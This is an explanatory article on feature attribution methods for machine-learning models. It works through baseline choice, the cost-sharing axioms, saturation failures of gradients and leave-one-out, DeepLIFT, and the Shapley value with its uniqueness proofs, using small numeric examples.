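# Baseline choice and fairness axioms in attributing a model's output to its input features

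## What does it mean to attribute an output to input features?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. An attribution assigns each input feature a number that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. If a bank's model turns an applicant's income, debts and age into a credit score, an attribution divides that score among the three features. In an image classifier the features are usually pixels, so the attribution is a heat map over the picture. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnostic network's result.

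Attribution methods often disagree. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. According to the survey, much of this disagreement comes from mathematical choices that users rarely see. The two that matter most are which reference input, called the baseline, to compare the actual input with, and how to divide an effect that several features produce only jointly.

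### The quantity to divide

A model can be written as a function f that takes a list of feature values x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number. For a classifier, which returns a score for every label, f is the score for the label under study. The baseline x′ is a second list of n values. The attribution problem is to divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the n features.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) poses this problem for business figures rather than neural networks. A firm's spending on an imported part is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Spending has risen since last quarter, and the firm wants to know how much of the rise to attribute to each factor. Last quarter's figures are the baseline, so the firm doesn't have to choose one.

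Attributing a neural network's output to its input features requires a baseline, an alternative input to compare against. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 600. How much of that score comes from her income of 30,000 depends on whether the alternative is no income or an average one. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Similarly, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) cite a review of the social science of explanation, which found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. A baseline expresses that alternative in numbers. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black picture.

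An attribution of this kind describes the model, not the world. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, separate three easily confused questions: how much a feature such as age matters in the process that generated the data, how much age affected the value that a particular fitted model returned, and how the outcome would have changed had a particular person been five years younger. Attribution here answers the second question, for one input at a time.

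### Two small functions

The function f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 5 at the input (1, 1). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 and changing x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 3, regardless of the other feature's value, so (2, 3) seems like the only reasonable attribution. For any linear function, the same reasoning credits each feature with its coefficient times its change from the baseline.

Now take f = x₁·x₂ at the same input and baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1, but f(1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 0, so changing either feature alone has no effect. The output changes only when both features change, and no other fact about the function determines which of them produced the increase.

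For two features, one identity covers both cases. The total change f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂) is the sum of three terms:

- the effect of feature 1 alone, f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂);
- the effect of feature 2 alone, f(x′₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂);
- the interaction, f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x₂) + f(x′₁, x′₂).

Investment analysts have long used this same split to compare a portfolio with a benchmark. They report an allocation effect (different amounts invested), a selection effect (different returns) and a leftover. Suppose the benchmark has 100 in an asset class at a return of 5%, and the portfolio has 150 at 8%. The portfolio gains 12, compared with 5 for the benchmark. Of the extra 7, allocation accounts for 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 and selection for 100 × 0.03 = 3. The leftover is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, the extra return on the extra money. Sun and Sundararajan remark that the analysts need this leftover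 to make the effects add up to the total but learn nothing from it.

The baseline sets the size of all three terms. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1):

| Baseline | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¾ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With baseline (1, 0), feature 1 does not change, so feature 2 gets credit for the entire change in output. Sarpong and Commey use this function to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong, because they use different baselines. With baseline (0, 0), the entire change comes from the interaction between the features, so a rule has to divide it between them. This gets harder with more features, since three features give three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

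### Why not choose the rule by experiment?

Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing several attribution rules on real networks and keeping the one that worked best, but they gave up on the idea. One standard test takes the pixels with the highest attributions, randomly alters their brightness and measures how far the score drops. A large drop is taken as evidence that the attribution is right. But the altered pictures may look unnatural, and the score may drop merely because the training data contained nothing like them.

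Another test uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object, and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the box. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a cabbage butterfly photograph in which much of the attribution fell on the leaf. The attribution could be wrong, or the network could be recognising cabbage butterflies partly by the leaves they sit on. None of the tests the paper considered could distinguish between problems caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. The paper therefore turned to axioms, which are conditions that people can debate in advance, using functions small enough for everyone to see what they do.

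The premise that experiments cannot identify the right attribution rule has held up fairly well. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still call empirical evaluation a significant challenge, although they go on to reject most of the axioms. But the premise does not imply that axioms can identify the right rule. Using axioms moves the dispute to whether each axiom is right, which has to be argued case by case.

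### Cost sharing

Most of the axioms come from economics. Suppose two towns build a reservoir together, and the cost depends on how much water each of them demands. Economists call the problem of dividing the bill cost sharing. In attribution, the model corresponds to the cost function, the features to the towns, the feature values to their demands, the baseline to zero demand, and the attributions to their shares of the bill. The two best-known attribution rules of this type, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients, both have forerunners in the cost-sharing literature. Baseline Shapley averages over the orders in which one can switch features on, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from baseline to input.

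Sun and Sundararajan list two differences between splitting a bill and attributing an output. A bill starts from zero demand, whereas an attribution compares two arbitrary points, the baseline x′ and the input x. A negative share of a bill also makes no sense where more demand never lowers the cost, but negative attributions are ordinary. Debts, for example, lower a credit score. Computing separate bills from zero for x and x′ and then subtracting does not resolve the first difference. This treats the change as a path from x′ down to zero and back up to x, so the result depends on how f behaves near zero, even if neither the input nor the baseline is there.

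The uniqueness claims of 2017 ran into counterexamples, partly because these differences kept results about cost sharing from carrying over to machine learning as expected. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) recount this history in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and supply repaired versions of the claims.

### Five axioms

Below, aᵢ(f) is the attribution that a rule gives feature i for the model f, with x and x′ held fixed.

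**Completeness.** a₁(f) + … + aₙ(f) = f(x) − f(x′)

Game theorists call completeness efficiency, and in cost sharing it means that the shares add up to the total cost. It gives attributions the same unit as the output, so an attribution of 0.2 stands for 0.2 of the change in output. In Sun and Sundararajan's import example, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each factor's change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30. These sum to 130.5 instead of 86, so they could not be used to set bonuses. Verdinelli and Wasserman, however, see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. They are writing about importance across a whole population, but the objection also applies to x₁·x₂. One might think that neither feature should get any credit alone and that the two should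 get 1 jointly, but completeness requires the individual attributions to add up to the full change.

**Dummy.** If f does not depend on xᵢ, then aᵢ(f) = 0

Under the dummy axiom, a town that adds nothing to the cost of the reservoir, whatever it demands, should pay nothing. Likewise, a feature the model does not use should get zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point to fairness audits, where a non-zero attribution to an unused protected feature would wrongly suggest that the model uses it. But a lending model may ignore race and still use the applicant's postcode, which is a good proxy for it. The axiom gives race zero attribution in this case, though Kumar and colleagues describe a running dispute over whether such indirect influence should count.

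**Linearity.** aᵢ(αf + βg) = α·aᵢ(f) + β·aᵢ(g)

If a system averages the outputs of two models, its attributions should be the average of the two models' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi add that any attribution forces a function into a sum of separate contributions, so a rule should at least preserve the sums that are already there. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom corresponding to linearity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". But they also show that without linearity, a rule could give zero to dummy features and divide the total equally among the rest. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ that means 2.5 each. This rule meets the other four axioms, so the attribution (2, 3) depends on linearity.

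**Symmetry.** If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then aᵢ(f) = aⱼ(f)

When two features play the same part in the function and have the same values, nothing in the problem itself justifies giving them unequal credit. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline zero, symmetry and completeness together give each feature ½. Causal knowledge from outside the problem might justify unequal credit. If one feature is known to cause the other, there is a case for crediting the cause, and Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to relax symmetry for this purpose. They worry that the attribution would then depend on how much causal knowledge the user has.

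**Implementation invariance.** If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then aᵢ(f) = aᵢ(g) for every i

One network might return x directly and another might compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output should not depend on such details, since training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. They show that two established methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, violate this condition. Cost-sharing theorists never had to state it because they work with the cost function directly. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that one can also consider methods that depend on the implementation, and an engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer may well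 prefer one.

### How far the five axioms go

Completeness, dummy and linearity determine the attributions except for how to divide the interaction between features. If f depends only on x₁, completeness and dummy assign the whole change in output to feature 1. Linearity extends this to any sum of one-feature functions, a result that Sun and Sundararajan prove for any number of features. With two features, each therefore receives the effect it has alone plus some share of the interaction.

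Taimeskhanov and Garreau think that even this is too much. They prove that for a smooth f, every rule that meets completeness, dummy and linearity (and a continuity condition) gives each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small when f has little curvature. All such rules are therefore similar and may share the same faults. They would keep only linearity from the three axioms. The result is strongest for nearly linear functions, because the limit on the remainder is too loose to guarantee much agreement where f curves sharply.

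The five axioms still allow different attributions, as x₁·x₂ shows again at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero. The output changes by 3, all of it from the interaction between the two features. Symmetry does not apply, because the two values differ. One rule splits every interaction evenly and returns (1.5, 1.5). Another gives the whole interaction to whichever feature moved further from its baseline, splits it evenly in a tie, and returns (3, 0). Both rules meet all five axioms, but the second is plainly bad because its attributions depend on the units. If x₂ is a weight in kilograms, restating it in grams turns its move of 1 into a move of 1,000 and shifts all the credit to feature 2, although the prediction is the same.

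## Why does zeroing one feature, or taking the gradient, give wrong credit at saturated points?

The two simplest attribution methods have no rule for dividing credit for interactions between features. One takes the gradient of the output at the input, and the other sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and measures how much the output drops. Both can give zero credit to the features that raised the output.

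### The gradient at a flat point

A model's gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. In a linear model these rates are the coefficients, and engineers often debug such models by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient the natural counterpart of these coefficients in a deep network. Multiplying the gradient by the feature values gives an attribution known as gradient × input, which needs only one backward pass through the network.

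The paper's counterexample has a single feature. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, a function common in neural networks. From the baseline x = 0, the output rises in step with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the input x = 2, the output has risen from 0 to 1, but the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit even though x is the only feature that could have caused the rise. The gradient therefore violates the paper's sensitivity(a) axiom.

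**Sensitivity(a).** If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ(f) ≠ 0

Any rule that satisfies completeness and gives nothing to unchanged features also satisfies sensitivity(a), because the one changed feature then receives the whole difference.

A region where the output has flattened like this is called saturated, even if it still slopes slightly. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient × input would credit the feature with about 3% of the change it caused. Another popular approach, fitting a simple model to points near the input, doesn't reliably help, since those points may all lie in the flat region too.

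Gradient × input can also give too much credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a unit that returns max(0, x − 10) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). At x = 10.1 its output is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so gradient × input credits x with 10.1. At x = 9.9 the credit is 0. The method gives too much or too little credit for the same reason, which is that it extends the slope at the input back to the baseline as if the function were a straight line.

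### Removing one feature at a time

A second feature makes the problem harder to avoid. The function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds two features and caps the sum at 1, like a detector that needs only one unit of evidence. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), it receives four. This is the one-feature example with x₁ + x₂ in place of x, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the same small network to illustrate saturation.

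The output rises from 0 to 1, but both slopes at (3, 1) are zero, so the gradient gives (0, 0). Leave-one-out credits each feature with the drop in output when that feature alone goes back to its baseline value. Since f(0, 1) and f(3, 0) are both 1, neither removal lowers the output, and leave-one-out also gives (0, 0), even though it takes a large step instead of a tiny one.

Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, resetting it undoes the whole change. In f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it correctly gives x a credit of 1. Sensitivity(a) therefore doesn't rule out the error at (3, 1), where two features have changed. That error violates completeness, because the credits add up to 0 but the output rose by 1.

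Researchers widely use leave-one-out under other names. In image recognition it is called occlusion, and they cover one part of a picture at a time. In genomics they simulate a mutation at one position of a DNA sequence at a time and run the model on each mutated sequence. Suppose a network detects a short DNA pattern to which a protein binds, and the sequence contains two copies, though one is enough for the full score. Mutating either copy alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Masking a longer stretch that contains both copies would lower the score but not divide the credit between them.

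Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a credit of 1. These credits sum to 2, although the output differs from its baseline value by only 1. Gradient × input gives the same credits, since both slopes are 1.

### Counting each interaction too often

A quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend accounts for both errors. It extends the split into single effects and an interaction from two features to any number. Let f(x_T) be the model's output when the features in the set T have their input values and all others have their baseline values. The dividend of a set S of features is

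H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature the dividend is the effect of changing that feature alone. For two features it is the interaction term, and for a larger set it is whatever the set adds beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that leave-one-out gives each feature the sum of the dividends of every set it belongs to. Resetting feature i to its baseline value removes every dividend whose set includes i and leaves the others unchanged. An interaction among k features is therefore counted k times when the features' attributions are added up.

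| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1) | x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividend of feature 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividend of the pair | −1 | 1 |
| Change in output | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Adding one feature to the baseline | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the saturated function, the pair's dividend is negative because the features are redundant. Either alone raises the output to 1, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out subtracts the whole overlap from each feature's separate effect, which leaves each with 1 − 1 = 0. In the product, the dividend is positive, and leave-one-out credits all of it to each feature.

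The error grows with the size of the interaction. Deng and colleagues describe a classifier that scores a picture as a study room by 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three objects present, the score is 5. Leave-one-out gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, a total of 9, because it credits the full interaction term of 2 to each of the three objects.

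Switching on one feature at a time from the baseline, with the others still absent, also gives wrong credit, because it credits each feature only with its own dividend and ignores the interactions. The attributions are (1, 1) for the saturated function, which sum to twice the actual change, and (0, 0) for the product. With ten features each equal to 1 and the same cap of 1, the attributions would sum to 0 under leave-one-out and to 10 under this method.

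Both methods give wrong credit because the fractions of an interaction that they assign to features don't add up to one. Deng and colleagues therefore require that an interaction be credited only to the features that take part in it, and that their shares add up to the whole. The Shapley value meets this requirement by splitting the interaction equally, though other splits can meet it too. They derive their results from Taylor expansions, which strictly speaking don't exist for ReLU networks, but the result about leave-one-out follows from the definition of the dividends and holds for any function.

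### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a method called DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to give credit at saturated points without running the model once per feature. Instead of the slope at the input, it uses the average slope between the baseline, which they call the reference, and the input. It computes this for each unit of the network in turn:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and record how much every unit's value changes.
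2. For each connection between units, compute a multiplier, which is the contribution to the later unit's change divided by the earlier unit's change. Where a unit just adds up weighted inputs, the multipliers are the weights.
3. For a unit that applies a curve to a single number, such as a ReLU, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This is the Rescale rule.
4. Multiply the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, and add up the routes. The feature's attribution is the resulting multiplier times the feature's own change.

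The running example can be written as f = 1 − ReLU(z), with z = 1 − x₁ − x₂. Between the baseline and the input, z falls from 1 to −3, a change of −4, while ReLU(z) falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The Rescale rule therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1/4, although its slope at the input is 0. The two minus signs cancel, so each feature also has a multiplier of 1/4. Feature 1 changed by 3 and feature 2 changed by 1, so their attributions are 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. For the unit max(0, x − 10) at x = 10.1, the Rescale rule gives x a credit of 0.1 instead of 10.1.

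The Rescale rule still misses some dependencies. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1), the output is 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Feature 1 gets 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and feature 2 gets 1. Yet setting feature 1 to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the attribution (0, 1) misleading because both features matter to the result, though one could defend it on the ground that the smaller number sets the output.

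Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative inputs to a unit separately. Here x₁ pushes the ReLU's input up by 3 and x₂ pushes it down by 1. The upward push raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its average effect is 2.5. The downward push has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, so its average effect is −0.5. Feature 1 then gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and feature 2 gets 0.5. In the running example, both features push the ReLU's input in the same direction, so RevealCancel leaves the attribution at (3/4, 1/4).

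A drawback of RevealCancel is that when a unit stays off because its input is only noise, the rule may still credit the positive part of that noise for the effect it would have had without the negative part. The Rescale rule gives such noise no credit.

Completeness does not remove every effect of saturation. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, applied to x₁ + x₂. With both features at the baseline of 0, the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) it is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0). At (100, 100) the output is still almost exactly 1, but DeepLIFT gives (0.25, 0.25), so feature 1 gets half as much credit even though its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore attribute the number that goes into the final sigmoid instead of its output. This makes attributions easier to compare across inputs, but they then describe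 a score rather than a probability, and units deeper in the network can still saturate.

### How much saturation matters in practice

The evidence in the 2017 paper is mixed. In one experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, used attributions to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase, and measured how far erasing them moved the network's output from the original digit towards another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Integrated Gradients also corrects for saturation, because it adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, but it did about as well as plain gradient × input. The researchers concluded that saturation was probably uncommon in this data. The test covers one small network on simple images, so it can't show how common saturation is elsewhere.

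In a second experiment, the researchers inserted binding sites for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. When the network had to detect whether both sites were present, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 site a credit of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, fixed this. Detecting both sites is much like taking the smaller of two numbers, which is the case they designed RevealCancel for, so the experiment shows that the rule works on its intended problem but not that it is better in general.

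*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which presented an earlier version of DeepLIFT, shows that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces to gradient × input when every unit is piecewise linear, as a ReLU is. On such networks, LRP would also give zero credit at saturated points, although Sundararajan and colleagues group it with DeepLIFT as a method that avoids the problem of flat regions.

### Two networks that compute the same function

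The main objection to DeepLIFT is that it violates implementation invariance. True slopes obey the chain rule: the slope of a whole calculation can be worked out from the slopes of its steps, and the result is the same however one breaks the calculation up. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this fails for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. The formula they give for the failure is actually an identity when each step passes on a single number, because the intermediate differences cancel. The trouble starts when a unit combines several inputs, as in their concrete example:

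- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The numbers inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, where neither is positive and both networks return 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

In the first network, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of ½. Feature 1 raises that input by 3 and gets a credit of 1.5, while feature 2 lowers it by 1 and gets −0.5. In the second network, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The change in x₁ raises the inner ReLU's input by 3 but its output by only 2, so feature 1 gets 2, and feature 2 gets −1. Both attributions satisfy completeness, but the credit for feature 2 is twice as large in the second network. One table in Sarpong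 and Commey's survey lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but this pair of networks is a counterexample.

RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it also works on a network's individual units, so it isn't guaranteed to give matching attributions for other pairs of equivalent networks. Gradient × input always gives equivalent networks the same attributions, but here they are (3, −1), which add up to 2 instead of 1.

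Some backward-passing methods fail both tests. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which produce heat maps for images, discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU. In the first network, both methods always give feature 2 zero credit, even though raising x₂ from 0 to 2 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 0.

### The case for leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures exactly how the output would change if one feature alone went back to its baseline value. In the running example the output would not change at all, so DeepLIFT's credit of 3/4 for feature 1 is not the amount the output would fall if that feature were removed. An engineer deciding whether a system can do without one sensor needs the leave-one-out number, and so does an applicant who asks whether the bank would have approved her without her second job. Sarpong and Commey recommend this kind of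 question for debugging. They associate it with Shapley values that set absent features to a baseline, but those values average over many combinations of features, while leave-one-out measures only the change in question.

Leave-one-out also satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, and fails only completeness. The objection to it is therefore only as strong as the case for dividing the whole change in output among the features. Someone who wants to know the effect of one specific removal doesn't need the effects of separate removals to add up to the whole change. The gradient can be defended similarly, since it correctly describes the effect of a very small change to the input.

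Zero attributions are misleading when people take them to mean that the model doesn't use a feature. Suppose a lending model can infer an applicant's ethnicity from either her surname or her postcode, and lowers her score if either points to a minority. If both do, removing just one changes nothing, so an auditor who relies on leave-one-out would clear both. Units inside a network can be redundant in the same way. The auditor could remove features in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, leave-one-out takes 21 runs of the model, adding every pair takes another 190, and covering every subset takes about a million.

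## What does Shapley-style fairness require?

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, converts a model's outputs on every subset of its features into one number per feature, which is that feature's credit.

Shapley wrote about cooperative games, which have n players and a value function v, where v(S) is the amount the players in the set S can earn without the others. The empty set earns 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose employee 1 would earn 10 alone, employee 2 would earn 4 alone, and the two would earn 20 together. The problem is how to divide the 20 between them.

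### An average over orders of arrival

Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in profit. If employee 1 comes first, each receives 10. If employee 2 comes first, employee 2 receives 4 and employee 1 receives 16. An employee's Shapley value is the average of what they receive over all possible orders, which is 13 for employee 1 and 7 for employee 2.

For n players, the formula is

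φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not include i.

The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is player i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when all n! orders are equally likely. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

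### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

Four of the axioms for attributions have counterparts for games. A game has no feature values, so these versions refer only to what groups earn:

- **Completeness.** The players' shares add up to v(N), where N is the set of all players.
- **Symmetry.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that includes neither i nor j, then i and j get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then i gets 0.
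- **Linearity.** The shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.

Shapley used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the first requires that if only the members of a set T affect what a group earns, their shares add up to v(T). Completeness follows when T contains all the players. If T leaves out only a dummy, the other players' shares add up to the whole amount, so the dummy's share is 0.

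The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms uses unanimity games as building blocks. In the unanimity game u_T, a group earns 1 if it includes every member of T, and 0 otherwise.

1. Write v as a sum of unanimity games, v = Σ c_T·u_T. The coefficients c_T are the Harsanyi dividends from the previous section, with v(S) in place of the model's output. The values of v determine them one at a time, from single players up to larger sets, so there is exactly one way to write v like this.
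2. Divide each term c_T·u_T. Players outside T are dummies and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By completeness the shares add up to c_T, so each member gets c_T/|T|.
3. Add up the shares. By linearity, player i's share in v is the sum of c_T/|T| over all the sets T that include i.

Each of these steps determines the payments uniquely, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over orders satisfies them. In any single order, the payments add up to v(N), a dummy receives 0, and each player's payment in a sum of games is the sum of their payments in the separate games. Averaging preserves these properties. Interchangeable players receive equal averages because each order can be paired with the one in which they swap places.

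The company's profit consists of 10 from employee 1, 4 from employee 2 and 6 from their interaction. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members, so employee 1 gets 10 + 3 = 13 and employee 2 gets 4 + 3 = 7. In the study-room classifier, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, which adds up to the score of 5.

The proof needs all four axioms. Without the dummy axiom, the company could pay each employee 10 regardless of what they contribute. Without completeness, it could use the Banzhaf value, a rule from game theory that averages an employee's marginal contributions over all groups of the other employees, weighting each group equally. Suppose three employees earn 1 together and nothing otherwise. Each adds 1 only when joining both of the others, which is one of four possible groups, counting the empty one. The Banzhaf value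 gives each employee ¼, so ¼ of the earnings remains undivided.

### Monotonicity instead of linearity

Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as fair. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982; journal version 1985) shows that a different condition can replace both linearity and dummy.

**Strong monotonicity** requires that player i's share be at least as large in the game v as in the game w whenever i's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in v as in w.

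Suppose a bank retrains its model, and income now adds at least as much to an applicant's score as before, whichever other features are present. Strong monotonicity requires that the credit for income not fall. It compares two models, whereas demand monotonicity compares two values of a feature in the same model.

Strong monotonicity excludes the earlier rule that divides the total equally among all features except dummies. That rule gives each feature of 2x₁ + 3x₂ a credit of 2.5. If the coefficient of x₂ falls from 3 to 1, each feature gets 1.5, so feature 1 loses credit even though it still adds 2 in every case.

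Young proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity. The main step applies strong monotonicity in both directions. If a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the player's share cannot be larger in either game, so it is the same in both. A player's share therefore depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

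The company shows how this settles the division:

1. Start with the interaction alone, 6·u_{1,2}. By symmetry and completeness, each employee gets 3.
2. Add the 10 that employee 1 earns alone. Employee 2's marginal contributions have not changed, so employee 2 still gets 3. The total is now 16, which leaves 13 for employee 1.
3. Add the 4 that employee 2 earns alone. Employee 1 still gets 13, and employee 2 gets the remaining 7.

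With more players, the proof is by induction on the number of terms in the sum of unanimity games. A term whose set does not include player i does not affect i's marginal contributions, so removing it leaves i's share unchanged and gives a game with fewer terms. Players who belong to every term's set are interchangeable and divide what is left equally.

Young's 1982 proof covers games in which the value of two separate groups together is at least the sum of their values apart. The saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂) fails this condition because each feature alone raises the output to 1, and both together also raise it only to 1. But the induction above does not need this condition.

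Young's proof uses the condition that equal marginal contributions receive equal shares. He remarks that this condition is much weaker than dummy and linearity combined and "seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". This makes the Shapley value easier to defend against someone who rejects linearity, but not against someone who objects to dividing interactions equally, because the equal division still comes from symmetry.

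### Baseline Shapley

Chen and colleagues point out that a model is not a game. A game takes a set of players as input, but a model needs a value for every feature and usually cannot run with some missing. Applying the Shapley value to a model therefore requires first deciding what v(S), the value of a set S of features, means.

Baseline Shapley uses the input values for the features in S and the baseline values for all the others:

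v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S})

Here v(∅) is f(x′) rather than 0, but subtracting f(x′) from every v(S) would make it 0 without changing the marginal contributions. Other value functions fill in absent features using data instead of a single baseline.

For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the features can switch from their baseline values to their actual values in either order. If feature 1 switches first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and feature 2 adds nothing, so the credits are (1, 0). If feature 2 switches first, they are (0, 1). Baseline Shapley averages these to get (½, ½), which adds up to the output's change of 1. It subtracts half of the features' overlap from each feature's solo effect, while leave-one-out subtracts all of it from both.

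Shapley values also help an auditor whose lending model could infer ethnicity from either a surname or a postcode. When either one alone lowers the score by the full amount, each is attributed half of the drop, so the audit no longer clears both. A feature with a small attribution can still have a large effect on its own, because if ten features could each produce the whole effect alone, each is attributed only a tenth of it.

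In Baseline Shapley, the values 3 and 1 affect the attributions only through the model's outputs at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), which are 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the input were (300, 1), the outputs and attributions would be the same. If it were (3, ½), the attributions would be (¾, ¼), because feature 2 alone would raise the output only to ½. Someone who thinks of the function as adding up evidence may well object that feature 1 supplied three of the four units and should get more credit than feature 2.

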